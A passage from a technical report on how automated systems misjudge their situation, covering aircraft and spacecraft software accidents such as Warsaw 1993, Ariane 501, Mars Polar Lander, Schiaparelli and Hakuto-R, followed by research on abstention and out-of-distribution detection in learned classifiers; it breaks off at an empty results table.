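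States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts has been negotiating a draft known as the rolling text. Colijn and Podar criticise the September 2024 version for relying too heavily on testing and human control. Under its mandate, the group is to set out the elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be a binding treaty, and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so any state can block the result.

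## Aircraft and spacecraft software, 1993 to 2023

The Patriot crews had about a minute to question their computer's output. A pilot who has just touched down has a few seconds, and nobody on Earth can intervene while a spacecraft lands on Mars, because a radio signal takes minutes to arrive. Engineers therefore gave these craft software that determined whether the craft had landed, which way up it was or how far away the ground was, and then acted on the result. In several accidents the hardware worked and the software largely met its specification, but the designers had written that specification for a different situation. Inquiries into these accidents identified the condition in the program that selected the wrong response.

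### A landing that did not count as one

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway. Two of the 70 people on board died, a pilot and a passenger.

Besides its wheel brakes, an A320 has two other ways to slow down. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift, so that the aircraft's weight settles on its wheels. Thrust reversers send part of the engines' flow forwards. Both can be disastrous in the air, so the software blocked them until it judged that the aircraft was on the ground. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) sets out the conditions, which amount to

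$$\text{spoilers allowed} = (L \land R) \lor W \qquad\qquad \text{reversers allowed} = L \land R$$

$L$ is true when the shock absorber on the left main leg is compressed, and $R$ when the right one is. Compressing each takes a load of at least 6,300 kilograms. $W$ is true when the wheels on both main legs are turning faster than 72 knots. The symbol $\land$ means "and", and $\lor$ means "or". The table below covers every combination, assuming the pilots have selected both devices.

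| Shock absorbers compressed | Wheels on both legs above 72 knots | Spoilers | Reversers | Typical situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | Blocked | Blocked | In flight |
| Neither | Yes | Allowed | Blocked | Light touchdown on both legs |
| Both | No | Allowed | Allowed | On the ground at low speed |
| Both | Yes | Allowed | Allowed | Normal landing |
| One | Yes | Allowed | Blocked | Uneven touchdown, all wheels turning |
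| One | No | Blocked | Blocked | Warsaw: on the runway at high speed, with weight on one leg |

The rule assumes that a landing aircraft will almost immediately either press down on both landing gear legs or spin the wheels on both. The last row breaks that assumption, and the program treated the aircraft as still in flight. This was therefore a misassessment, and a programmer looking for inputs the code did not cover would have found none.

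The aircraft came in fast and banked to the right partly because of reasonable precautions. The control tower had warned of windshear, a sudden change in the wind along the flight path, and Lufthansa's manual allowed up to 20 knots of extra speed in windshear if the runway was long enough. The tower also reported a wind from the front right, so the pilot banked right to counter it, but by then the wind had shifted to a tailwind. The aircraft crossed the start of the runway area at 50 feet and 159 knots, when the reference speed for its weight was about 130 knots.

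The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the runway. At that speed the wings still carried much of the aircraft's weight, and the left landing gear did not compress until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The logic was partly circular, because spoilers help put weight on the wheels, but the software would not raise them until it detected weight on the wheels or wheels turning fast. The pilots braked and selected reverse thrust, but neither worked, and they could not override the lock. Once the left landing gear compressed, the spoilers and reversers deployed, and the wheel brakes began to work about four seconds later on a film of water. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres beyond it.

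The aircraft might just have stopped before the end of the runway if the software had recognized the first contact as a landing. During its run along the runway, it slowed by an average of about 2.1 metres per second every second. At that rate, it would have needed $87^2 / (2 \times 2.1) \approx 1{,}800$ metres to stop from its speed at first contact, 87 metres per second, and 2,030 metres of runway remained. By the time the left leg compressed, it needed about 1,490 metres and had 1,275. This rough calculation ignores the seconds that the devices take to deploy, which would have used up much of the margin.

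The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause. They had landed with a tailwind of about 18 knots when the limit was 10, although their instruments displayed the wind, and they could still have abandoned the landing. The commission treated the braking logic as a design feature that affected their actions. This ranking is defensible, but it leaves out how similar the crew's error was to the braking logic's. The pilots also acted on outdated information, since the wind reports reaching the tower were late, and the right leg's bounce made them wrongly believe that both legs were down.

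The commission asked Airbus to study an emergency control that would operate the spoilers and reversers regardless of the software's output. According to later accounts, Airbus reduced the load needed to register compression to about two tonnes per landing gear leg. This change makes the situation in the last row of the table less common but leaves the lock in place.

There is a good case for keeping the lock that prevents thrust reversers and ground spoilers from deploying in flight. On 26 May 1991, a thrust reverser on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 opened as the aircraft climbed over Thailand. The aircraft broke up, killing all 223 people on board, and investigators never established what had opened the reverser. In 1970, an Air Canada DC-8 pilot raised the ground spoilers by mistake some 60 feet above a runway at Toronto, and 109 people died. A lock that releases in the air can kill everyone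 on board, while one that releases a few seconds late on landing uses up runway, and there is usually enough to spare. An emergency override would also give pilots a new way to deploy the spoilers too early by mistake, as happened at Toronto.

Inquiry reports are also a one-sided record of such logic, because nobody opens an inquiry when a lock stops a pilot from raising the spoilers too early and the flight continues. The Warsaw accident is good evidence that the rule defined "on the ground" incorrectly, but it can't show that aircraft would be safer without a rule.

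### A number that fitted the old rocket

Europe's new launcher, Ariane 5, first flew on 4 June 1996. About 37 seconds after the ignition sequence began, it swerved, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the failure to an *inertial reference system*, which uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to calculate which way the rocket is pointing and how fast it is moving. The rocket carried two, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software that had changed little since Ariane 4.

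Part of that software aligned the unit while the rocket stood on the pad. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. This let controllers restart the countdown, if it stopped in its last few seconds, without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 was prepared for launch differently and did not need it, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

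The alignment function calculated the horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The program converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4, the value never came near that limit during those 40 seconds. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the value exceeded the limit.

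The engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that might overflow. They protected four. They left the other three unprotected because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent and believed these variables were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That belief was correct for horizontal bias, one of the three, on Ariane 4. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and the board found no evidence that anyone had checked the reasoning against trajectory data.

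The overflow occurred in a calculation that no longer had any purpose, and it could have been harmless. It led to disaster because the specification required the unit to report a failure and shut down its processor after any exception. Shutting down makes sense after a random hardware fault, because an identical standby unit will probably still be working, but it does not help when both units share a design error. The standby unit had already hit the same overflow and shut down a fraction of a second earlier, so both units were off even though neither had a hardware fault.

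The main computer then made a second error. The active unit had sent it diagnostic data while failing, and the main computer processed this as flight data, which falsely indicated that the rocket was far off course. The computer swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct the course, the airflow tore the boosters from the main stage, and the rocket destroyed itself as designed. NORAD's display had failed for a similar reason in 1979, because its designers had assumed that all the data it received came from the sensors.

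Testing could have exposed the problem. The engineers had planned to include the real units in full-flight simulations, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead, partly because they considered the units already qualified. After the accident, the board's investigators ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

The board recommended switching off the alignment function at lift-off, including trajectory data in specifications and tests, and identifying every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it might receive. It also wanted software to be presumed faulty until shown to be correct, which reversed the project's practice. Finally, it recommended that no sensor should stop sending "best effort" data. That would have saved this rocket, because its attitude data were sound until the shutdown. Twenty years later, however,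 a European spacecraft crashed on Mars after its software kept using the best value it had.

### Two landers on Mars

NASA lost contact with its Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999, the day it was due to land. The lander was to descend by parachute and then on rocket engines, which had to stop at touchdown. A magnetic sensor in each of its three legs was meant to detect contact with the ground, and the software treated a contact signal as real if it lasted for two consecutive readings.

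The sensors also gave brief false signals when the legs unfolded, while the lander was still hanging from its parachute. The software was meant to ignore anything that happened before it began to check for touchdown, at a height of 40 metres. According to JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), it retained the earlier signal instead. When the check began at 40 metres, the program would have found a touchdown already on record and shut down the engines. The lander was then falling at about 13 metres per second. Under Martian gravity it would have reached the ground at

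$$v = \sqrt{13^2 + 2 \times 3.7 \times 40} \approx 22 \text{ metres per second}$$

which is nine times the speed it was designed for.

This account is a reconstruction, because the lander sent no data during its descent. The board could not rule out several other explanations, including a steep slope at the landing site and loss of control during the powered descent. But tests on three sets of legs had produced the false signals, and most of the signals lasted long enough to count as real. Because the lander had three legs, the board thought it almost certain that at least one had registered a false touchdown, and it had "little doubt" about the probable cause.

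The engineers had two good chances to catch the fault. Before launch, the contractor, Lockheed Martin, tested how the legs unfolded on the complete lander. According to Spaceflight Now, Thomas Young, who chaired a separate inquiry, told reporters that the sensors were wired incorrectly and gave no signals during the test. The engineers corrected the wiring but did not repeat the full test, according to NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001). Then, after another Mars spacecraft was lost in September 1999, a team of more than 50 senior specialists drew up a fault tree for the landing, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes. The tree included a premature signal from the touchdown sensors, but the contractor's description of the software convinced the team that the design dealt with it.

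Accounts differ on what kind of mistake this was. The JPL board wrote that the software "was not properly implemented", which sounds like a coding error. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, reported that the requirement told programmers to ignore false signals but did not describe the ones that occurred when the legs unfolded, so the programmers did not allow for them. NASA's account supports the magazine's, since neither the software requirements nor the test plans required a check that the software would ignore brief false signals. The people who knew how the legs behaved had not documented it where the programmers would find it.

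To fix the fault, engineers only had to make the program discard any touchdown signal recorded before the check began. They had corrected the problem on the next polar lander by the time the inquiries reported in March 2000, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*. NASA later flew that spacecraft as Phoenix, which landed safely in 2008.

Schiaparelli, a European test lander, reached Mars on 19 October 2016. Its parachute opened as planned, but the lander swung and rotated faster than the engineers' model had predicted. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* explains that the rotation briefly exceeded what the lander's motion sensor could measure. A sensor in this state is *saturated*, and its output shows only that the true value is at or beyond its limit.

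The sensor raised a warning flag. While the flag was up, the navigation software treated the lander as turning steadily at the maximum measurable rate, and kept adding that rotation to its estimate of the lander's orientation. The lander was actually swinging to and fro, so most of the movement cancelled out. By the time the flag cleared, the estimate was wrong by about 165 degrees, as if the lander were almost upside down. The engineers had expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds, too short for much error to build up. Nobody had recorded how long it would actually last when they accepted the sensor, according to the inquiry findings that West East Space reproduces.

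The error was harmless until the radar switched on. The radar measured the distance $r$ to the ground along its beam, and the software converted this to a height, $h = r\cos\theta$, using the estimated angle $\theta$ between the beam and the vertical. For a beam pointing straight down from 4,000 metres, the true angle is zero and the height is 4,000 metres. If the software instead estimates the angle as 165 degrees, the cosine is about −0.97 and the calculated height is roughly −3,900 metres, which is underground.

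The software compared the radar data with the motion sensor's data and detected a disagreement, which lasted more than five seconds. The designers had reasoned that landing without the radar was impossible, so after five seconds the software used the radar data anyway. It never checked whether its estimate of the lander's orientation was wrong, and it had no rule against negative altitudes.

The false height was below the limit for releasing the parachute, so the software released it. The braking thrusters were to stop when the lander's total energy, potential plus kinetic, fell below a threshold. In the example above, the potential energy is about $3.7 \times (-3{,}900) \approx -14{,}400$ joules per kilogram. Even at 100 metres per second, the kinetic energy adds only 5,000, so the total is far below zero and the condition for stopping is met at once. Schiaparelli's thrusters fired for three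 seconds instead of about 30. The lander then fell from 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at about 150 metres per second. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* describes how it switched on its surface equipment before impact.

The inquiry found no fault in the parachute, and the radar and thrusters appeared to have worked, according to Spaceflight Now's *Probe into crash of ESA lander recommends more checks*. The rotation that saturated the sensor was real. The inquiry blamed the modelling of the parachute, the handling of saturation, weak fault detection and recovery, and poor management of subcontractors. Among other measures, it recommended more checks on the next lander, and investigators thought such checks could have saved Schiaparelli even after the sensor data had gone wrong, according to BBC News' *Schiaparelli*.

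### Requirements, and a method for finding the missing ones

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had argued since before the Ariane accident that most software-related accidents stem from flawed requirements. In her account, accidents happen when software carries out instructions that are incomplete or rest on a false assumption about its surroundings, not because it wears out or breaks as a valve does. A program can be reliable, in that it always meets its specification, and still be unsafe. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* (2004), she examined five losses, including Ariane 501 and Mars Polar Lander, and found overconfidence in software, reuse without a fresh safety analysis, and specifications that left out what the software must not do.

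Testers can find coding errors by comparing a program with its specification, but they need another method to find errors in the specification itself, because a program that follows a wrong specification still matches it. The same difficulty arises with the hazards in road vehicles that engineers later called functional insufficiencies.

A sceptic could object that Leveson's argument is too easy to make after an accident, because almost any accident can be redescribed as a missing requirement. One could say that the A320 should have counted one compressed leg as a landing, or that the crew's manual should have forbidden them to land. Her claim also fits some accidents better than others. It fits Ariane well, since the unit's supplier had followed the specification. It fits Mars Polar Lander only if one accepts that the requirement was too vague to implement correctly, and Schiaparelli's missing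 value for the saturation time was as much a failure to inspect a purchased part as a missing requirement. The claim is most useful as advice about where to look before an accident, and Leveson developed a method for doing so.

The method is *System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, or STPA, which she presented in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). Older methods often start from a component and ask what happens if it fails, which is of little help when nothing fails. In STPA the analysts first state the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They draw the system as a set of controllers, human and automatic, with the commands each can give and the feedback each receives. Then they take every command in turn and ask when it would be unsafe. There are four possibilities:

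1. The controller does not give the command when the system needs it, as when the A320's software withheld reverse thrust on the runway.
2. It gives the command when that is dangerous, for example by opening a reverser in flight.
3. It gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order, as Mars Polar Lander probably did in shutting down its engines.
4. It stops too soon or continues too long. Schiaparelli's thrusters stopped 27 seconds too soon.

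Finally, the analysts ask what could cause each unsafe command. Leveson says that every controller has a *process model*, an internal picture of what it controls, and that many accidents happen when this picture no longer matches reality. In this report's terms, a wrong process model leads to misassessment. For the reversers, the analysts would ask what could make the software record "in flight" when the aircraft is on the runway. They might answer that one leg could stay uncompressed in a banked landing, or that the wings could still be producing lift at high speed. Either answer leads to the last row of the table.

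Nobody can list every situation a system might meet, but an analyst can review every command, because the designers chose the commands and there are few of them. The analysis still cannot be guaranteed complete, because it depends on what the analysts know. Someone who did not know about the false signals from the lander's legs could ask the right question about engine shutdown and miss the answer.

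In their *STPA Handbook* (2018), Leveson and John Thomas write that in comparisons with older methods, STPA found the same scenarios and many others, often involving software in which nothing had failed. This is encouraging, but it comes from the method's developers, and finding more scenarios does not show that accidents fell. Mars Polar Lander also shows a limit that applies to any such analysis. The specialists used a fault tree, an older method, and identified the right hazard before the landing. They lost the lander because they accepted a description of the software's behavior instead of testing it.

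### Plausibility checks, and one that rejected the truth

A *plausibility check* compares a reading with what physics, another instrument or earlier data would allow. Schiaparelli lacked the simplest kind, a limit on the range of accepted values, which would have rejected any negative altitude before landing. Other checks limit how fast a value may change or require two sensors to agree.

The Boeing 737 MAX has two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but its original stall-prevention software used only one at a time and did not check whether they agreed. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, the software responded to false readings from one sensor as if the aircraft were about to stall, and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and does not act if they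 disagree by too much.

Navigation software usually checks a measurement against its own prediction. It discards a measurement $z$ if

$$|z - \hat{z}| > k\sigma$$

where $\hat{z}$ is the value it expected, $\sigma$ is the typical size of the error and $k$ is a number that the designers choose, such as 3. The formula measures only the size of the gap, which could be large because the sensor is wrong or because the prediction is. By discarding the measurement, the software always blames the sensor.

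In April 2023 the Japanese company ispace lost its first Moon lander, Hakuto-R, because the software treated an unanticipated change in terrain as a sensor fault. As the lander approached its site in Atlas crater, it passed over the rim, where the ground dropped by about three kilometres. Its altitude sensor correctly measured a sudden increase in height. According to the analysis that ispace published the following month, the gap between this reading and the software's own estimate was too large, so the software classified the sensor as faulty and stopped using its data. The designers had added this filter to keep the lander stable if the sensor failed.

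From then on the lander relied on its altitude estimate. It carried out the landing sequence as designed and slowed to less than one metre per second at what it calculated to be ground level, but it was still about five kilometres up. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell. In lunar gravity, a fall from five kilometres ends at about $\sqrt{2 \times 1.62 \times 5{,}000} \approx 127$ metres per second.

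The company had changed the landing site after the critical design review of February 2021, the stage at which engineers approve a detailed design. It had run many landing simulations, but these did not adequately cover the terrain along the new route. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the sensor has a one-in-1,000 chance of producing a three-kilometre error during a descent. Over a plain, the chance that the ground drops three kilometres might be one in 100,000. If such a jump appears, the odds are 100 to 1 that the sensor is at fault, and the software is right to discard the reading. On a route that crosses the rim, the drop is certain, so the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that the sensor is right, and applying the same rule would be disastrous.

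The rim was on maps of the Moon, but the filter's designers had not allowed for a landing route on which a correct reading would look like a sensor fault. Ariane's engineers had made the same kind of mistake when they carried over a limit that was safe on another trajectory.

A filter of this kind can also perpetuate its own error. When the software rejects a good measurement that would have corrected the estimate, the estimate stays wrong, and the software rejects the next good measurement for the same reason. Designers can prevent this by treating a long run of consistent rejected readings as evidence against the estimate. A broken sensor may give erratic readings or stick at one value, whereas Hakuto-R's would have kept reporting heights that fell steadily as the lander descended.

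Schiaparelli's software had a rule of this sort, which readmitted the radar after five seconds of disagreement. On Hakuto-R that rule would probably have restored the correct altitude while there was still fuel to land. On Schiaparelli it failed because the software combined a good radar measurement with a bad estimate of orientation. Discarding the radar would not have saved that lander either, because the remaining data still indicated that it was nearly upside down. When two sources disagree, at least one is wrong, and choosing between them requires further evidence, such as a third independent sensor or a map of the terrain.

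The same information can also be useful for one decision and misleading for another. Hakuto-R's estimate was good enough to keep the lander upright and descending gently, even though the estimated height was wrong by kilometres. When that height reached zero and the legs had not touched the ground, the software had a second sign of trouble, and the lander still had some fuel. The software could then have gone back to the rejected sensor, but only if someone had programmed that response beforehand.

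A system also needs something safe to do when a check fails. An aircraft can often climb away and try again, and engineers have built simple backup controllers for machines that have a safe state within reach. A lander in its final descent has no such state and cannot stop to wait for a person, so its designers must choose in advance which doubtful source of information it should use.

After the crash, ispace said it would revise the software and simulate a wider range of terrain. The company's second lander crashed in June 2025 because the laser instrument that measured its height returned valid readings too late for the lander to slow down. This was a different fault, so the flight was a poor test of whether ispace had fixed the filter.

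## Learned classifiers and inputs unlike their training data, 1957 to 2026

A learned classifier has no single piece of logic that investigators could blame for a wrong response, as they could in the lander crashes. Training fits the classifier's numbers to a set of examples, and those numbers then determine the label of every other input, including those unlike any of the examples, which researchers call *out-of-distribution inputs*. A classifier that could recognize these inputs could decline to label them and leave the decision to a fallback or a person, which is called *abstention*.

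An ordinary classifier can't do this, because of the formula, called softmax, that turns its score $s_k$ for each label $k$ into a probability:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

These probabilities always add up to 1. If the only labels are "dog", "frog" and "bird", the classifier divides all the probability for a photograph of a raccoon among those three and has to assign it one of them. A result of 90 percent for "dog" means at most that the picture looks more like a dog than like a frog or a bird. Adding a label for "anything else" does not solve the problem, because the designers would then need training examples of everything else.

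### Chow's rule for abstention

C. K. Chow, an engineer who studied machines that read printed characters, proposed a rule for abstention in 1957 and developed its theory in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose that a wrong label costs 1, a correct label costs nothing and an abstention costs $c$. If the highest probability is $p_{\max}$, giving that label costs $1 - p_{\max}$ on average. Abstaining is cheaper when

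$$1 - p_{\max} > c, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p_{\max} < 1 - c$$

If passing a smudged cheque to a clerk costs a fifth as much as misreading it, then $c$ is 0.2 and the machine should abstain whenever its top probability is below 80 percent.

Under the rule, a cheque exactly at the threshold has a 20 percent chance of being misread. If the bank raises the threshold slightly, so that the machine rejects another 1 percent of all cheques, the share of all cheques misread falls by about 0.2 percentage points. Chow could add up such steps to calculate the error rate from the rejection rates, without checking any labels.

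All of this assumes that the probabilities are right. In practice engineers have only a classifier's estimates, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes how they plug these into Chow's formula. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that the rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each label. Separate thresholds can compensate for a classifier that is regularly overconfident about one label, but they can't correct its probabilities for the raccoon, because every label on the list is wrong.

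### High confidence far from the data

Take a classifier with two labels that multiplies each input by fixed weights and adds no constant. Suppose an input gets scores of 1 and 0. Softmax gives the first label a probability of

$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1} + e^{0}} \approx 0.73$$

With a threshold of 80 percent, the classifier abstains on this input. If every number in the input is multiplied by ten, as if a sensor had returned a signal ten times as strong, the scores become 10 and 0, the probability rises to 99.995 percent, and the classifier accepts the input. If the training data contained nothing nearly so strong, the second input is the less familiar one, and the classifier should have abstained on it instead. The error occurs because the probability depends on an input's distance from the boundary between the labels, and it keeps rising with that distance even where there are no training examples.

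Modern networks are much more complicated than this, but many behave the same way far from their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, its scores are $f(x) = Vx + a$, where $V$ is a table of weights with one row for each label and $a$ is a list of constants.

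Multiplying almost any input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$ moves it outwards along a straight line. Because there are only finitely many regions, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves, where the scores are $\alpha Vx + a$. As $\alpha$ grows, the constants $a$ matter less and less, and the gap between the highest score and the others grows in proportion to $\alpha$, as in the two-label example. The top probability therefore approaches 1. The proof requires that no two rows of $V$ be identical, a condition normally trained networks almost certainly meet.

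No threshold below 100 percent can catch these inputs. Dividing all the scores by a constant before applying softmax, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only means that $\alpha$ has to be larger. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks avoid the problem. These networks score an input by its closeness to stored examples, so an input far from all of them gets about the same probability for every label. Hein and colleagues left open how to obtain this guarantee from an ordinary network.

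The theorem does not strictly apply to images, because pixel brightness cannot increase without limit. Hein and colleagues therefore also tested images of random noise, multiplying the pixel values until a network reached 99.9 percent confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as dogs and trucks. When they forced the pixels back into the permitted range, four ordinary networks still had confidence above 95 percent on at least 98.7 percent of the images.

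They then retrained the networks to spread their probability evenly over noise images, including the nearby variations that produced the most confidence. The share of overconfident results fell to 3.4 percent for the CIFAR-10 network, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures, but only to 50.2 percent for a network trained on photographs of house numbers. In most cases, scaling up the noise by an attainable factor, about 45 for CIFAR-10, still produced 99.9 percent confidence. After retraining, the noise had to be scaled up further to cause overconfidence, but the problem remained, as the theorem predicts.

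### Open-set recognition

Computer vision researchers had already tried to limit the range of inputs to which a classifier applies a label. In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues objected that almost all tests of recognition software were "closed set", meaning that every class in the test had also appeared in training. In an *open-set* test, some classes are new, and the software must be able to answer "unknown".

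They measured how open a problem is by comparing the number of classes in training with the numbers that the software must identify and that it meets in the test:

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times \text{training classes}}{\text{test classes} + \text{target classes}}}$$

If a program is trained on ten classes, has to identify those ten, and is tested on no others, the openness is zero. If the test contains 90 classes, the openness is $1 - \sqrt{20/100}$, or about 55 percent. Outside a laboratory nobody knows the number of test classes, and Scheirer and colleagues expected openness to approach 100 percent for almost any unrestricted problem.

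Their main target was the support vector machine, then a standard classifier, which in its simplest form separates two classes with a flat boundary. Everything on one side counts as "dog", however far it lies from any dog in the training set. They called the space far from known examples *open space*, and defined the risk of giving a label there as

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_{O} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}$$

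Here $f(x)$ is 1 where the classifier gives the label and 0 elsewhere, $O$ is the open space, and $S_O$ is a large ball that contains both the open space and the examples. The formula gives the fraction of the labelled space that lies far from any example.

Suppose a classifier uses a single measurement running from −100 to 100, its examples of dogs lie between 2 and 4, and the boundary with other animals is at 1. Anything more than one unit outside the range of the dogs counts as open space. The classifier labels everything from 1 to 100 as "dog". Of those 99 units, 95 are open space, so the open-space risk is 95/99, or about 0.96. A second boundary at 6 would leave five units labelled "dog", one of them open space, and reduce the risk to 0.2. Scheirer and colleagues' "1-vs-set machine" adds such a second boundary and positions both by minimizing the open-space risk plus a weighted measure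 of errors on the training data.

The formula depends on a decision about what counts as far away, and it treats every part of open space as equally important. Scheirer and colleagues argued that without any knowledge of unknown classes, there is no reason to favour one part over another, and they offered the formula as only one possibility. But real novelties are not spread evenly. A wolf falls close to the dogs, inside the second boundary, so it adds nothing to the open-space risk.

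*Towards Open Set* (2016) extended the idea to deep networks. It added a layer called OpenMax, which uses patterns of activity near the end of the network to estimate the probability that an input belongs to an unknown class. It also proved that OpenMax limits open-space risk.

### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested a simpler method that needs no new layer. They agreed that the top softmax probability is a poor measure of confidence. When given random noise, a classifier of handwritten digits had an average top probability of 91 percent. But the top probability might still be useful for ranking inputs if novel ones tend to get lower values than familiar ones.

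They measured this with the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen novel one. Guessing gives 50 percent and perfect detection gives 100. The top probability separated CIFAR-10 pictures from photographs of other scenes with an AUROC of 95 percent, and digits from the noise with 90 percent, despite the high confidence on the noise. It did less well on text that resembled the training data. In a program trained to tag parts of speech in newspaper articles, it separated the articles from tweets with an AUROC of 80 percent, but from weblogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's, with only 61 percent. The program's average top probability on the weblogs was 93 percent.

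This became the standard baseline, and other researchers soon improved on it. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) divided the scores by a constant and altered each image slightly before classifying it, which made familiar and novel images easier to tell apart. With a threshold that accepted 95 percent of familiar images, the share of novel images also accepted fell from 34.7 to 4.3 percent in the paper's main example.

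A more direct approach is to train a second model on the inputs without their labels to estimate how likely each input is. The classifier would then abstain on unlikely ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained such a model on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The model gave the house numbers a higher likelihood than its own training pictures, which included dogs and trucks. In bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a more likely image, the house numbers averaged 2.389, the training pictures 3.386, and unused pictures from CIFAR-10 3.464.

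Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a gap of about 1.075 bits per number between the house numbers and the unused pictures comes to roughly 3,300 bits, which makes the likelihood $2^{3300}$ times as high for the house numbers. The whole distribution had shifted, so the result was not caused by a few odd images. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern with other types of model and other pairs of collections. Models trained on clothing, for example, assigned higher likelihoods to handwritten digits. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10.

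This can happen, for example, if each of the 3,072 numbers independently follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The most likely image is then a featureless grey, with every number at zero. Yet almost no image drawn from these bell curves is close to it, because thousands of small deviations add up to a typical distance of about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$. A plain image can therefore be more likely than any typical one and still be unlike the images in the collection. Nalisnick and colleagues gave a similar mathematical explanation, based on the average and spread of the pixel values, but only for a restricted type of model. They advised against using such models as detectors until researchers understood them better.

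### When detection cannot be learned

For several years, detection methods had worked on some data and failed on others. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), which they later expanded as *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang, Li and colleagues asked whether any method could succeed in general. In their setting, a method learns only from familiar examples, then receives a mixture containing an unknown share of novel inputs. They call detection *learnable* for a set of possible worlds if, given enough training examples, a single method can get as close as one likes to the best achievable result in every one of them.

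The first obstacle is that familiar and novel inputs can look the same. Suppose the delivery robot's camera returns a picture of a flat brown surface that could be a muddy path or floodwater, and suppose stopping for a path is as bad as driving into floodwater. The robot should drive on in a dry town where 1 percent of such pictures show water, but stop in a town where 60 percent do. The training pictures show only paths, so they are the same for both towns. A method that learns from them must therefore give the same answer in both towns and be wrong in one, and adding more pictures of paths would not change this.

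Fang and colleagues prove that such overlaps make detection unlearnable across all possible worlds for any family of classifiers that offers at least two ways of dividing inputs into familiar and novel. Even without overlap, detection can still be unlearnable if the set of possible inputs is infinite and the family has a finite *VC dimension*, a measure of how many different patterns of labels it can produce. Neural networks of a fixed size usually have a finite VC dimension, which in ordinary classification normally guarantees that learning works.

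Fully connected networks can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs that do not overlap with familiar ones only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of even the small CIFAR-10 size, so meeting it is of little practical help.

Some of the results are positive. When the familiar data can come from only a finite number of sources, such as a fixed list of training collections, Fang and colleagues give an exact condition for success. For each source, the family of classifiers must contain one that is nearly as good as possible both on the familiar inputs and on every kind of novel input that may appear alongside them. They say that images with clearly different content and style can meet their conditions, but conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

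Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found this theory too pessimistic, given that detectors work reasonably well in practice. The theory is pessimistic partly because it requires the same amount of data to give the same guarantee whatever distribution the inputs come from. When they relaxed this requirement, detection became learnable in several cases that the theory had ruled out. Both sets of results still require assumptions about which novel inputs may appear, and a designer may not know enough about an unanticipated situation to make them.

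### Inputs close to the training data and inputs far from it

Much of the field now uses a benchmark called OpenOOD, which divides its tests into *near* and *far* sets. Near sets contain new classes that resemble the familiar ones in meaning, such as other animals and objects, while far sets contain something quite different, such as textures or handwritten digits.

The table below shows how two detectors do on each group. *AOE* (2026) reports the figures for the softmax baseline, which are averages over several test sets. The figures for the second, newer detector come from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) and are for single test sets. This detector is based on CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, and it compares an image with the names of the familiar classes and with a list of other words. CIFAR-100 is a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes,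 and the standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes. The figure after each AUROC is the share of novel images that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95 percent of the familiar ones.

| Familiar images | Detector | Near: AUROC / wrongly accepted | Far: AUROC / wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
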